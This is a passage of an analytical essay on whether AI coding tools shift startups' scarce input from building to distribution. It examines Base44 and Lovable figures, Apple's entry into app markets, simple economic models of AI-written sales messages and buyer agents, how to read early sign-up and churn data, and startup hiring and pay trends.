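Engineering also determined how much marketing was worthwhile. At the start of 2026, Base44 had a gross margin of about zero, because running AI models cost nearly as much as customers paid. A company that spends $180 to win a customer who pays $30 a month never recovers the money at a zero margin, but recovers it in ten months at 60%. In June, Wix introduced its own AI model for Base44 and expected the margin to reach about 60% in the second half of the year. It planned to spend all the savings on sales and marketing. In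 this case, better technology increased the return on distribution, as the theory of complements predicts.

The marketing may still prove to be a mistake. On the same call, Wix's president, Nir Zohar, said that Base44 did not yet keep monthly customers as well as Wix did, and the first yearly subscriptions had not come up for renewal. In November, Wix lowered its forecast for free cash flow, the cash left after running and investing in the business, from a high-teens percentage of revenue to about 16%. EconoTimes' *Wix Trims 2026 Free Cash Flow Margin Outlook to Near 16%* (2026) reports that spending on selling Base44 was the main reason.

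Abrahami also described agencies that used to charge $1,000 for a website and now charge $15,000 or $30,000 for an app made with Base44. He was repeating what happy customers had told him, but it shows how people who already have clients can profit from cheap software development without owning the technology. This is also a risk for Wix, because some agencies now use Wix less and Base44 more.

### When Apple enters a market

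An established company can give a new feature to people who already use its products. Apple has an extreme form of this advantage because it can put software on every iPhone with an update. Developers call it "Sherlocking" when Apple copies an independent app. The term comes from Apple's search program Sherlock, which took over the functions of an independent app called Watson.

In *Sherlocking*, Leyden (2026) studied 22 cases between 2016 and 2021 in which Apple introduced a product that competed with other developers' apps. In ten, Apple released a separate app, such as a translator or a measuring tool. In the other twelve, it built the feature into the iPhone's operating system, as it did with health tracking. Leyden identified the competing apps from their descriptions, then compared them with similar apps on Google Play, where Apple's product was absent.

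After Apple entered, 22% fewer new competitors appeared than the comparison with Google Play would predict. Leyden found no detectable rise in the number of apps leaving the store. Competing apps gained ratings faster than before, which suggests more demand, but the gains went to apps that differed from Apple's product. The closest competitors gained nothing and may have lost users.

When Apple built a feature into the operating system, the share of free apps also fell by 7.6 percentage points, while a separate Apple app made almost no difference. A free product from Apple takes the users who don't want to pay, so its competitors have more reason to charge the people who want something better.

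These results suggest that reach matters but doesn't decide everything. Apple could reach every iPhone owner at no extra cost, yet apps that offered something different benefited. But an app can stay in the store for years after its maker has given up, so the fact that apps didn't leave is weak evidence that the businesses were healthy.

The comparison with Google Play may also overstate how many apps Apple deterred overall. Leyden cites an earlier study in which developers who published in both stores responded to Apple's entry by putting more effort into Google Play. If some also launched new apps there instead, that would widen the gap between the stores without reducing the total number of apps. The effects also varied widely around the average, and many of the 22 markets showed no effect on most measures.

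All of this happened before coding agents. Brian Balfour, who writes about how software companies grow, believes large companies now copy new products much faster. In *How To Navigate The AI Distribution Shift*, he repeats an estimate that a startup's lead has shrunk from more than 24 months to between three and six. By that estimate, a startup that wins 500 customers a month would have 1,500 to 3,000 customers when the copy arrives, instead of more than 12,000.

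Evidence on finished work suggests that AI agents may not make copying a competitor's product much faster. Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12% in the work that companies completed with agents, and a 12% increase would shorten a 24-month project only to about 21 months. The effect on copying could be larger, because the original product shows what to build and agents have improved since the study's data ended. But slow reviews and approvals at large companies still give startups some protection from being copied.

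### Platforms that open and then close

Companies that own a platform also decide what others may do on it. Apple has long restricted apps that download and run new code, which complicates offering an app that builds other apps. In 2026, Apple took action against app-building tools. Even a company that makes software cheap to create may therefore need Apple's permission to reach iPhone users. Levels's game ran in a browser, so no store had to approve it, but he also had to find players without a store's help.

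Balfour argues that platforms treat developers well only for a time. At first, several companies compete to become the main platform. The leader then opens to outside developers and gives them free exposure, because their products make the platform more useful. Once its position is secure, it restricts free exposure to sell adverts, copies the most successful products and takes a larger share of revenue. He expects AI assistants to follow the same path and thinks ChatGPT is the most likely to win.

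If Balfour is right, a founder without an audience has a short time to reach customers cheaply. He advises startups to commit to one platform early and to build their own relationship with customers before that platform closes. He supports this with well-known examples such as Facebook but doesn't count the startups that chose the wrong platform. A reader of the essay objected that connecting a product to several assistants takes little extra work, unlike building separate iPhone and Android apps in the 2010s. Coding agents strengthen this objection because they reduce that work further.

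### Products that beat greater reach

Balfour's own examples suggest that companies with more users often lose to companies with better products. Facebook and Google began with fewer users than MySpace and Yahoo, but overtook them. He therefore recommends judging a platform by how well it keeps its users, and treats size as necessary but not sufficient.

His most recent example is Cursor, the code editor that Levels used. It competed with GitHub Copilot, whose owner, Microsoft, already had a large sales force and relationships with millions of developers. Copilot's market share fell from 100% to 45% in a year, according to Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Microsoft's reach did not keep Cursor out, although Ramp's customers may not be typical, and Copilot could still have grown if the market more than doubled.

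Cursor and Base44 both sold a new kind of product that was useful within minutes and easy to show to a colleague. Many people were already looking for such a product, and customers could sign up without a salesperson. These advantages make customers unusually cheap to win, so product quality and novelty probably explain the companies' early growth better than an existing audience does. A new payroll system would have none of these advantages, even if it were just as good.

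Another success that people credit to fast building depended on existing customers. vibecodehq reports that Qconcursos, a Brazilian education company, had two developers rebuild its premium product in two weeks with Lovable, another app-building tool, and took in $3 million in the first 48 hours. The company already had a platform with four million exam questions. Two developers without an existing business could perhaps have built the software as fast, but they would have had no customers to sell it to at launch.

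### Why cheaper messages may not make customers cheaper

AI can write a thousand personalized sales emails for less than a person charges to write one. How this affects a startup depends on whether its rivals have the same tool. Economists use the Tullock contest to model rivals who spend money to win shares of a fixed prize.

Suppose n startups sell similar products, and the customers who will buy this month are worth W in total. Each startup wins customers in proportion to its share of all the messages that buyers receive. If it sends m messages out of a total of M, and each costs c, its profit is

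W·m/M − c·m

Each startup keeps adding messages until the next one only just pays for itself. When all n have the same costs, each sends

m = W(n − 1)/(n²c)

Multiplying this by c gives what each startup spends, W(n − 1)/n², which doesn't depend on the cost of a message. If AI makes messages ten times cheaper, each startup sends ten times as many, spends as much as before and wins the same share of customers.

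Suppose ten startups compete for 100 customers worth $1,000 each, and AI cuts the cost of a message from $1 to 10 cents.

| Who has the AI tool | Messages from each startup | Customers for each | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9,000 | 10 | $1,000 |
| One startup: the one with it | 89,100 | 90 | $81,200 |
| One startup: each of the other nine | 1,090 | 1 | $12 |
| All ten | 90,000 | 10 | $1,000 |

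The first startup to use the tool does extremely well, which gives the other nine a strong reason to adopt it. Once they do, the gain disappears. Each customer still costs $900 to win, but winning one now takes 9,000 messages on average instead of 900. Founders who complain that nobody answers emails any more could be right, and so could sellers of AI tools who boast of their early customers' results.

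Cheap messages would therefore leave the advantage of an audience intact. A founder whose followers already want to hear from them saves $900 per customer both before and after AI arrives. The earlier model of entry produced a shift towards distribution when building became cheaper and this saving stayed the same, as happens here.

The model's weakest assumption is that the prize, W, is fixed. Better messages may reach people who would otherwise never have heard of a useful product, which raises W. If W rose by 20%, each startup's profit would rise from $1,000 to $1,200, but its spending would rise by $1,800, so nine tenths of the gain would go to sending more messages. W can also fall if buyers get so many emails that they stop opening any from strangers.

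In advertising auctions, AI can similarly leave the cost of winning a customer unchanged. If it makes all companies' adverts more effective, the companies bid more for ad space, as may have happened at Meta.

To test AI-made adverts and emails, a company can randomly send AI-written messages to half its list and human-written ones to the other half. The difference in results fairly measures the tool's effect for that company at that time. This is the case of the startup in the table that has the tool while the others don't. Measuring the effect when every seller has it would require giving the tool to all the sellers in some randomly chosen markets and to none in others.

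### When software chooses the product

AI may change distribution more by helping buyers than by helping sellers. People compare only a few products because comparing takes time. Suppose 50 programs would do a job, and their value to a buyer is spread evenly between nothing and $1,000. The best of k programs chosen at random is worth, on average,

1,000 × k/(k + 1)

so looking at the k-th one adds 1,000/(k(k + 1)). If each comparison costs the buyer $40 of time, it is worth looking at four programs. If an AI agent does it for 40 cents, it is worth looking at 49.

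If there are 50 programs and each buyer looks at four, the best program wins only 8% of buyers because the others never see it, so getting seen is worth a great deal. If AI agents look at 49 programs for each buyer, the best one wins 98%, whether or not its maker has an audience. Most of the value of reach would shift to skill. The makers of the other 49 programs would be worse off, since they would share 2% of buyers instead of 92%.

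This requires agents that can tell which program is best without using it for a year, and METR found that models are weaker at this kind of judgement. An agent that relies on reviews and online discussion will tend to favour products that people already discuss. Startups can also write web pages to influence the agent, as they do for search engines.

Companies may also have a person make the final decision. Immerman and Rodriguez (2026), in *Good news*, expect agents to give more weight to price and less to brand than people do, but they think familiar names will keep their appeal because the agents report to humans who worry about getting fired. They also expect agents to do much of the tedious work of switching suppliers, which would help newcomers. These are predictions rather than findings, and both authors work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in software startups.

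If most buyers come to rely on one or two assistants, the companies that run those assistants will control access to customers. They could rank products by merit while competing for users, then sell the top places, which would fit Balfour's cycle. A startup with the best of the 50 programs would then have to pay for the assistant to consider it.

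## What early sign-up numbers do and do not show

A startup's first sign-ups show that its message reached some people and interested them at the price, which is often zero. They don't show whether the product works well, how many other people would want it, or whether anyone will keep using it. But founders and investors often have little other evidence when they decide whether a new product needs wider distribution or further development.

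### From visit to renewal

Suppose two founders make a tool that lets house painters write price quotes on their phones. It is free for two weeks and then costs $30 a month. Following everyone who visits its website in the first three months gives these numbers:

| Stage | People | Share of the stage before | What the count measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited the website | 10,000 | | Reach, including people who aren't painters |
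| Signed up | 400 | 4% | Interest in the promise, at a price of zero |
| Sent a quote to a customer | 160 | 40% | Whether they had a use for the tool and could make it work |
| Paid for a month | 20 | 12.5% | Whether it seemed worth $30, at least once |
| Still paying three months later | 12 | 60% | Whether it went on being worth $30 |

People sign up before they have used the tool, so the 400 sign-ups measure the appeal of what the website promised. The same 400 would have signed up even if the tool had lost every quote they wrote. The 240 who never sent a quote may have found the tool confusing, or they may have been curious visitors with no houses to paint.

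Only 0.12% of visitors became lasting customers. At that rate, the founders would need about 833,000 visitors to get 1,000 lasting customers, and there may not be that many painters to reach.

More sign-ups don't necessarily mean more customers. If a startup removes a question from its sign-up form and sign-ups rise from 400 to 800, the extra people may be only mildly curious. If the number who pay stays at 20, the share of sign-ups who pay falls from 5% to 2.5%, even though the product and revenue haven't changed.

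### How far chance can mislead

With only 20 payers among 400 sign-ups, the 5% could easily have come out higher or lower by luck. A standard way to measure this is to ask which true rates, p, are compatible with the result at the 95% level. They are the ones for which

|0.05 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/400)

The share of sign-ups who pay could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.3% to 7.6%, so another 10,000 similar sign-ups might bring between 330 and 760 paying customers. Halving the width of that range would take about four times as many sign-ups.

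The retention estimate is even less certain because it is based on 20 people. The same method gives a range of 39% to 78% for the share still paying after three months. The company would lose 27% of its customers a month at the low end of that range and 8% at the high end. If it kept adding the same number of customers each month, it would end up more than three times as large at the high end.

### When early users are the wrong people

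The interval accounts only for chance variation. It assumes that later customers will resemble the first ones, and they often don't. Suppose 300 of the 400 sign-ups are people who enjoy trying new software, of whom 6% pay, and the other 100 are ordinary painters, of whom 2% pay. That gives 18 + 2 = 20 payers. If enthusiasts make up only 5% of the whole market, 2.2% of the market would pay, which is below the bottom of the interval. Collecting 40,000 sign-ups with the same mix would narrow the interval to between 4.8% and 5.2%, making the founders more confident in the wrong number.

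*Misadventures in experiments for growth* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2019) argues that new products change so much and so often that their figures may not be mature enough to base decisions on.

Cao, Koning and Nanda (2021), in *Sampling Bias in Entrepreneurial Experiments*, measured how much it can matter when a startup's early users aren't its target customers. They studied 5,742 young startups that first launched on Product Hunt between October 2016 and October 2018, when about 90% of the site's users were men. A product for women therefore got its first test mostly from men.

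To judge whom each product was for, they used a model that represents words as points in space, with words of similar meaning close together. If m is the point for "he", f the point for "she" and w the point for a word in the product's description, the word scores

(f − m)·(w − m) / |f − m|² − ½

A word's score is −½ for "he", ½ for "she" and 0 for a word halfway between. The researchers added up the word scores for each product description, giving more weight to distinctive words, and combined the results for three such word pairs. An app for pregnant women who need a seat on public transport scored near the female end, and a bib that catches beard clippings scored near the male end. Men on the site were about 25% less likely to vote for products in the top quarter of scores, so the score seems to capture real differences in appeal.

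Visits to the startups' own websites were on average just over 300% higher after launch. Products in the top quarter had grown like the others in the six months before launch, but over the following year they had about 45% fewer visits than products for both sexes. Products aimed at men had no such gap, so serving a narrower market can't be the reason. Products for women made by all-male teams fell behind just as much. The paper seems to report differences in logarithms directly as percentages, and if it did so here, the true gap is nearer 36%.

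The site's newsletter allowed a better test of whether the audience was to blame, which this comparison alone does not prove. Product Hunt sends the newsletter just after 7 a.m. Pacific time, and it mostly features older products. When it featured one that appealed strongly to women, more women visited the site that day. Founders who had launched earlier that morning could not have planned for this. Cao and colleagues scored 419 newsletters from 0 for the least female-focused to 1 for the most. At a score of 0, products for women fell behind by 0.88 in the logarithm of visits. Moving to a score of 1 added 1.28 (standard error 0.37), so the gap closes at a score of about 0.7.

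The newsletter in effect changed the audience without changing the products, so the study is some of the best evidence in this dispute that reaching the right people early affects a startup's growth a year later, whatever the quality of its product. But the launches took place years before coding agents, so they fit the view that distribution always mattered and can't show that AI has made it matter more. Visits also don't show whether anyone paid, and the sample includes only the 20 or so products a day that the site's staff chose to feature.

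The damage extended beyond distribution to building the product. Up to four years later, startups with products for women used fewer technologies on their websites, a rough sign that the founders had put in less work. This gap also shrank when the newsletter had brought in more women. Some founders had probably taken a poor launch as evidence that their idea was bad.

A founder who knows about the bias can't easily correct it. Suppose a product is meant for women, but 90 of its first 100 users are men. Ignoring the men leaves ten women, and if three of them like the product, the true share of women who like it could be from 11% to 60%. If 30 out of 100 women liked it, the range would be 22% to 40%. Including the men would give the founder a more precise estimate, but it would mostly reflect what men think.

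### How growth hides churn

A rising number of users can hide a product that hardly anyone keeps. If a people join each month and a share c leaves, the number of users after t months is

a × (1 − (1 − c)^t)/c

With 1,000 sign-ups a month, this gives:

| Months since launch | Users with 5% monthly churn | Users with 30% monthly churn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,853 | 2,190 |
| 6 | 5,298 | 2,941 |
| 12 | 9,193 | 3,287 |
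| Eventually | 20,000 | 3,333 |

After three months, the better product has only 30% more users than the other, a difference that one good week of publicity could produce, but in the long run it has six times as many.

Growth in sign-ups can hide churn for as long as it lasts. Suppose two companies' sign-ups each grow by 20% a month, but one loses 5% of its users a month and the other loses 30%. The first will eventually have 4.8 times as many users as its latest month's sign-ups, and the second 2.4 times. Both user totals will still grow by 20% a month, so a chart of user growth will look the same for both companies.

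The remedy is to follow each month's cohort separately, long enough to see whether its losses level off. For example, one product might keep 40% of a cohort after one month, 30% after two, 28% after three and 27% after four, while another keeps 60%, 36%, 22% and 13%. The second looks better after one month and after two. By the fourth month, the first has a group of users who stay, while the second is still losing about two fifths of its remaining users every month.

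### Why early counts reveal little about the size of the market

Founders also use early sign-ups to argue that a market is large. The standard model of how a new product spreads, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, shows why this rarely works. If M people will eventually adopt the product and N already have, the number who adopt in the next period is

(p + q·N/M) × (M − N)

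Here p measures how readily people adopt on their own, for instance because of an advert, and q how strongly they imitate others. Multiplying out gives

pM + (q − p)N − qN²/M

At the start, N is small, so the last term is almost zero. Early sign-ups therefore depend almost entirely on pM, the number in the first month, and q − p, the speed at which they grow. A large market of hesitant people can have the same pM as a small market of eager ones.

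A market of 10,000 people with p at 0.01 starts with 100 sign-ups in the first month, and so does a market of 100,000 with p at 0.001. In both markets, q is 0.2.

| Months since launch | Total adopters, market of 10,000 | Total adopters, market of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 359 | 364 |
| 6 | 946 | 988 |
| 12 | 3,120 | 3,858 |
| 24 | 8,695 | 29,746 |

After six months, total sign-ups in the two markets differ by 4%, although one market is ten times the size of the other. Chance or a slightly different value of q could explain the whole difference. The size of the small market becomes obvious only when its monthly sign-ups stop rising, in about the 16th month. By then, more than half of its people have signed up.

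The model assumes that people adopt once and never leave, and that M never changes. Churn and product improvements make early counts even harder to interpret. The founders of the quoting tool would learn more about their market by counting painting firms and asking a few dozen of them what they pay for now.

### How the counts get inflated

A product gets months' worth of attention in the few days around its launch. If 250 of the painting tool's 400 sign-ups came in launch week, the other twelve weeks averaged 12.5 sign-ups each. Projecting a full year from launch week gives 13,000 sign-ups, while projecting from the later average gives 650.

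Free offers let people sign up for a product, and even start using it, without paying. Lovable, the app-building tool that the Brazilian company Qconcursos used, has a free plan that requires no bank card and gives five credits a day, up to 30 a month, according to ChangeRadar's *Lovable*. Someone who opens four accounts gets four allowances and looks like four users. Companies can also reward activity directly. In May 2026, Lovable ran a three-day sweepstake with a prize of 1,000 credits. Entrants had to use at least five credits, one day's free allowance, on a project, so some projects probably exist only because of the prize.

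Bots inflate the number of sign-ups, which lowers the measured share of users who pay. If 100 of the 400 sign-ups were automated, the 20 payers came from 300 people and the true rate was 6.7% instead of 5%. The fake accounts make the startup's reach look better than it is and its product look worse, which could lead the founders to work on the wrong one. Bought votes, followers and reviews can help at first, because many sites rank products by popularity and fake votes can bring real visitors. The founders then can't tell how many would have come without the fake votes.

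Revenue is harder to fake, but annualising it assumes that no customers leave. The painting tool's 20 paying customers bring in $600 in their first month, which a founder could report as $7,200 of annual recurring revenue (ARR). If customers keep leaving at the rate of the first three months, the 20 will pay a total of about $3,300 over the year.

*You (Still) Can't Vibe-Code a Product* (Brodzinski, 2026) gives the example of Plinq, a Brazilian safety app for women that a founder without technical training built with Lovable. Lovable had publicised Plinq as reaching $450,000 of annual recurring revenue in three months, but a later report put its total revenue at about $100,000 in six months. The first figure equals $37,500 a month. Revenue at that level from the third month through the sixth would have totalled $150,000, so either revenue fell or the first figure was too high.

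Brodzinski lists two more startups that Lovable's tool helped to build. Quicktables reported €90,000 of ARR after two months and was later sold quietly. Lumoo reported €700,000 after nine months and was aiming for €1 million by the end of 2025, but announced nothing more about the target. His conclusion that neither did well is a reasonable guess, but a lack of news is weak evidence, and he chose the cases to defend an opinion he had already published. He also points out that Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, invested in both Plinq and Lumoo, so that funding isn't independent evidence of demand.

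### Seventy million projects

Osika wrote on 4 November 2026 that people had created more than 70 million projects with Lovable, according to Techkoll's *Svenska Lovable vill hjälpa användare att driva företag* (2026). A month later, LettsGroup's *Everyone Can Build an App. Good Luck Finding Someone Who Wants It* used the total to argue that the scarce resource in software is now the ability to attract customers. LettsGroup, which sells a platform for starting companies, concedes that not all of the projects are commercial products. More importantly, their creators may never have offered most of them to anybody.

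According to Lovable's documentation, a new project is unpublished, and only its maker and the people the maker invites can see it. Opening a shared link that contains a prompt can also create a project. The total therefore mixes businesses with homework, experiments, internal tools and second attempts at the same idea. It doesn't show how many people made the projects, how many they published or how many still work. Because it is a running total, it also doesn't fall when people lose interest. Many apparently do, since Lovable offers companies a feature that flags apps people built and forgot.

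The date is also unclear, because Sacra, a research firm, reports the same total for the company by September. "More than 70 million" could be accurate for both months, since *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (Verna, 2026) reports 1.2 million new projects a week.

Visits are somewhat more informative. Verna, who is responsible for growth at Lovable, reports more than a billion visits a month to apps built with the tool, or about 14 per project. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) gave 60 million projects and 900 million visits in August, or 15 per project. So average visits per project hardly changed as total visits grew. The average doesn't show how visits are distributed. It would be the same if 1% of projects got about 1,400 visits a month each and the rest got none. Some visits must also come from the makers themselves.

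Claims about income have similar gaps. In Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026), eight in ten people surveyed intended to make money from what they had built, but intending to earn money takes even less effort than signing up. Lovable separately announced that 35% "are already generating revenue", without making clear 35% of whom. If that meant 35% of all projects, 24 million products would have income, which is hard to believe at 14 visits each. Lovable added payments only in February 2026, so it has little direct evidence of what its users earn. Its usage and revenue figures are also self-reported, as Stan (2026) notes in *Lovable*.

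Lovable also surveyed just over 400 people who run businesses, startups or side projects with its tool, and the results are more informative about distribution. Techkoll reports that a third did not know where to start or where to find customers, and that another third had tried only posting on social media and asking people they knew. Few sign-ups would be weak evidence against these owners' products, because almost nobody had seen them. But the survey doesn't show that better marketing would have helped, and Lovable published it to introduce tools for finding customers.

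### Whether customers of AI products stay

Companies that sell AI products announce sign-ups and revenue much more readily than retention. Wix, for example, compared Base44's retention with its own without giving a rate. Yearly plans also delay evidence about retention, because a startup that sells them can report almost no churn for twelve months and then lose half its customers in the thirteenth.

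The best recent figure comes from Benchmarkit's survey of business software in general, where retained revenue fell from 88% to 84%. Yearly losses therefore rose by a third, from 12% to 16%. If a company wins $1 million of new revenue each year, its revenue would level off at $8.3 million with the lower loss and $6.3 million with the higher one. The survey doesn't separate AI products from others, so it can't show whether AI caused the decline.

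AI products may lose customers faster because people are still trying several at once and a rival with a newer model can appear within weeks. But AI products also improve quickly, so someone who gave up on a coding agent in early 2025 may have returned by 2026. A cohort can therefore shrink and then grow again, and a three-month measurement would miss the recovery.

Many solo launches on Product Hunt have no later updates, which suggests that makers abandon their products too. Users may then leave because nobody maintains the product, in which case poor retention reflects the maker's loss of interest as much as the quality of the original idea.

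### Telling poor reach from a poor product

A startup may have few customers because too few suitable people saw the product or because those who saw it didn't want it. We can't tell from the app store figures which explanation holds for whole markets, but a single startup can run tests to find out.

To compare their product with a rival's at equal reach, the founders of the quoting tool could recruit 300 painters, give a random half their own tool and the other half the rival's, and after a month ask everyone to pay to keep the tool they were given. Any difference in payment would come from something other than reach. Buying equal numbers of visits to both websites wouldn't allow this comparison, because the founders couldn't see how many of the rival's visitors signed up.

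Suppose 20 of 150 painters pay for the founders' tool and 30 of 150 for the rival's. The gap is 6.7 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 15, so the tools could be equally good. A rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

16 × p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the average rate and d the difference to detect. With p at 16.7% and d at 6.7 points, each group needs about 500 painters. Few new startups can recruit that many, although they can detect a very large difference with far fewer. Hiding the names of both tools from some of the painters would add a test of trust. If the rival wins only when people can see its name, its advantage is its reputation.

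Paid pre-orders measure demand before the product's quality can affect it. If 12 of 200 painters who see a description of the tool pay $60 in advance for the first two months, the founders know that some painters want this problem solved badly enough to spend money. Free sign-ups can't show that. But the buyers may include friends, and a pre-order isn't evidence that the finished tool will be good. Pre-orders mainly test the founders' judgement about what to build.

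Retention by source can show whether a startup is attracting the wrong users. Suppose 160 of 200 sign-ups came from a site for software enthusiasts and 40 from a painters' forum, and that after three months 8 of the first group and 20 of the second still use the tool. Retention is 50% among the painters but only 14% overall, so the product looks like it is failing when the founders mainly need to find more painters. If retention had been 14% in both groups, more sign-ups from the forum would not have raised it.

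Read together, the results point to different problems:

| Suitable people who see it | Share who pay | Share of payers who stay | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | High | High | Reach |
| Many | Low | High | The promise, the price or trust |
| Many | High | Low | The product |
| Many | Low | Low | The choice of problem, or the product |

These tests need some reach, but less than a launch does if the founders choose people carefully. LettsGroup describes how Skyvern, a startup that automates web browsers, reportedly found about 100 people already interested in the problem it was working on, wrote to them personally, and got around 30 replies and four early partners. Four partners are too few to establish a conversion rate, since the 95% confidence interval around 4% runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. But they can use the product every week and explain what stops them from relying on it.

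Even when a test shows that a product is weak, the founders still have to decide what to spend money on next. Suppose a visit to the painting tool's website costs 50 cents and the company keeps $24 of each $30 payment after running costs. Spending $1,000 brings 2,000 visitors and four paying customers. At the current churn of about 16% a month, the company keeps an average of $153 from each customer over time, so it gets back $613 and loses money. Cutting churn to 5% would raise the return to $1,920. Halving the cost of a visit would bring eight paying customers for the same money and raise the return to about $1,230. Either change would make the spending worthwhile, but buying more visits without one would increase the loss.

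## What hiring and pay say about which input is scarce

When a startup chooses between spending on its product and spending on finding customers, it is often choosing whom to hire. If distribution has become scarcer relative to building skill, startups should be offering higher pay to people who can sell and lower pay to people who can code. So far, the pay data mostly show the opposite. However, companies built around AI are hiring salespeople quickly, and two surveys show spending shifting from development towards sales.

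Almost all of these figures come from firms that invest in startups, lend to them or sell them pay data and recruiting software. Their datasets are large, but they rarely publish enough detail for anyone else to check the results.

### Why pay is a better test than headcount

Cheaper code can lead a startup to want more engineers, because projects that used to cost too much become worth doing. AI can also do part of a marketer's job, so a company may employ fewer marketers even as it depends more on marketing.

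Pay is harder to misread. A company gains by hiring until one more worker adds about as much as that worker costs, so relative pay roughly tracks the relative value of one more engineer and one more salesperson. The earlier formula for building and distribution then gives

w_E/w_S = A^((σ−1)/σ) × (E/S)^(−1/σ)

Here w_E and w_S are the pay of engineers and salespeople, E and S are the numbers employed, σ is the elasticity of substitution between them, and A is how many times more productive AI has made each engineer. If AI doubles each engineer's output and the numbers employed stay the same, engineers' pay relative to salespeople's halves when σ is ½ and rises by 41% when σ is 2. The founders' argument holds only if σ is below 1, in which case engineers' relative pay should fall. If AI also doubles salespeople's output, relative pay doesn't change.

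Headcount and relative pay can move in opposite directions, as in this invented group of startups:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 100 at $150,000 | 120 at $153,000 |
| Salespeople | 50 at $100,000 | 50 at $120,000 |
| Engineer's pay divided by salesperson's | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Engineers' share of the payroll | 75% | 75% |

These startups' headcount shifted towards engineering. They gained 20 engineers with a 2% raise, but ended up with no more salespeople despite raising their pay by 20%. Engineers had become easier to find, perhaps because coding agents let more people do the job, and people who could sell had become scarcer than engineers. If startups had wanted more engineers and the supply had not changed, engineers' relative pay would have risen along with their number.

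### Hiring that favours engineers

*Flatter, leaner, more technical* (2026), by SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks more than 650 million people's careers, compares recent hiring with 2019. It defines early-stage startups as companies that the top 100 venture firms backed and that closed a seed to Series B round (roughly the first three rounds of investment) in the previous four years. At these startups, engineering hiring was up 7% and product management hiring was up 2%, while marketing was down 18% and design was down 22%. Total hiring was down 4%, so engineering's share of it grew by about a ninth.

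That counts against the expectation that marketers will replace engineers. But the list of functions leaves out sales, and a comparison with 2019 includes the effects of the pandemic boom and the 2023 crash, so part of the fall in marketing may have nothing to do with AI. AI may also have caused some of the fall without making distribution less important. *Building The Modern GTM Org* (2026), a survey of more than 150 sales and marketing leaders by the investment firm ICONIQ, found that companies planned to expand sales teams by roughly 10% to 20% but hardly to expand marketing, partly because marketers already used AI so heavily.

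Startups also hire engineers with more experience than they used to. SignalFire puts entry-level hiring at early-stage startups about 76% below its 2019 level. A startup that hires more engineers but few beginners is probably looking for people who can judge and correct an AI agent's work, which fits the view that building skill is still the scarce input.

First hires point the same way but are weaker evidence. Walker (2025), in *Fewer Employees Is Now the Startup Flex*, reports that more than 7 in 10 first hires over the previous two years were engineers. The figure covers companies that use Carta, which sells software to manage share ownership and pay, and Walker gives no sample size or earlier figure for comparison. According to Pave, which sells pay data, the average startup hires an engineer first, a product person around eighth and salespeople later. The high share of engineers may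 therefore reflect a long-standing habit. It is also compatible with scarce distribution, because hiring an engineer frees a founder to sell.

AI-driven job cuts offer some evidence that building skill is becoming less scarce, but engineering may be cut most often partly because engineers are the largest group in many startups. In High Alpha's 2026 survey, engineering was the most common place for these cuts, at 41% of companies. In High Alpha's *Is Your Team Overstaffed for the AI Era?*, which uses the previous year's survey, engineering, product and design made up roughly 40% of staff, and the mix of departments had barely changed as teams shrank. Among the companies that had made AI-driven cuts, 26% had cut marketing and 15% had cut sales.

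### Where startups are hiring salespeople

The best-known evidence for a shift concerns sales-development representatives, who contact possible customers and book meetings for more senior salespeople. Growth Unhinged (2026), a newsletter sponsored by the online-commerce company Cleverbridge, used job-post data from Sumble to examine US companies that sell to businesses. Companies built around AI, whose products supposedly make these workers unnecessary, had more than doubled their sales-development staff in a year, while the wider market advertised 21% fewer such jobs.

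The comparison sets a number of employees against a number of adverts, so it is less striking than it sounds. A team of 100 that loses 30 people a year and cuts its openings from 50 to 40 advertises a fifth fewer jobs, but still grows by ten people if it fills them all. In a fairer comparison from the same report, sales-development jobs made up a 50% larger share of sales, marketing and customer-service adverts at AI companies than at all the companies studied.

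AI companies are also a small part of the market, employing 2% of its sales, marketing and service staff. If they employ a similar share of its sales-development staff, doubling their own added only about one such worker for every hundred in the market. Fast-growing companies also hire in every department, and if the AI companies' engineering teams had doubled too, the balance between building and selling would be unchanged.

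*The Agent Doesn't Sell Itself*, from the job board Fast AI Startup Jobs, compares hiring for distribution with hiring for building. It covers 28,414 roles open at 1,824 AI startups on 31 July 2026. Sales and partnerships made up 19.3% of openings at companies that make AI agents and 14.3% across all the startups. Engineering, research and product made up 46.6% at the agent companies and 50.2% overall.

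The board counted any company with "agent" in its tags, including Airwallex, a large payments firm with 590 of the 4,246 openings. Airwallex alone could explain the gap only if about half of its openings were in sales, because the sales share at the remaining companies would then fall to 14.3%. A more likely explanation is that companies hire more salespeople as they mature, so the gap may reflect how old the companies are rather than what they sell. Twelve companies, all at Series B or later, account for 42% of the agent openings, and Fast AI Startup Jobs' *startup hiring atlas* finds that engineering dominates openings at seed-stage startups and sales dominates in the middle stages.

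Sales made up a growing share of startup hires before coding agents arrived. Carta's *H2 2024 State of Startup Compensation* reports that salespeople rose from 14.8% of startup hires in 2020 to 19.9% in 2024. Agents can't have caused that increase, which fits the view that distribution was always a hard part of running a startup.

### What has happened to pay and equity

*How Startup Compensation Is Changing by Function* (Walker, 2026) provides the most direct version of the relative-price test, comparing pay for mid-level startup employees in January 2023 and March 2026. Engineers' salaries rose by 6% and their equity grants by 15%. Salespeople's base salaries hardly grew, and their equity grants were still smaller in March 2026 than in January 2023. Relative pay therefore moved towards engineers, the opposite of what we would expect if distribution were becoming the scarce input.

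But base salary leaves out much of what salespeople earn. Suppose a salesperson has a base of $80,000 and earns another $80,000 in commission. If sales rise by 20% and commission rises with them, total pay goes from $160,000 to $176,000, a 10% increase that would not appear in base salary.

The gap may also have started to close. Carta's *Quarterly benchmark refresh* (2026), which covers the second quarter, lists sales and engineering among the roles with the strongest salary growth. Equity grants for sales, marketing, product, finance and AI engineering rose by 6% to 8% in one quarter. That is too short a period to establish a shift, but the same pattern over a year or two would be real evidence of one.

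The largest gains have gone to engineers who build AI models and the systems around them. According to Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025* (2026), their median equity grant rose by 31% between January 2024 and February 2026, compared with nearly 11% for all non-managers. At startups worth $1 million to $10 million, the rise was 59% (Dowd and Neville, *How AI is changing the compensation game for VC-backed startups*, 2026).

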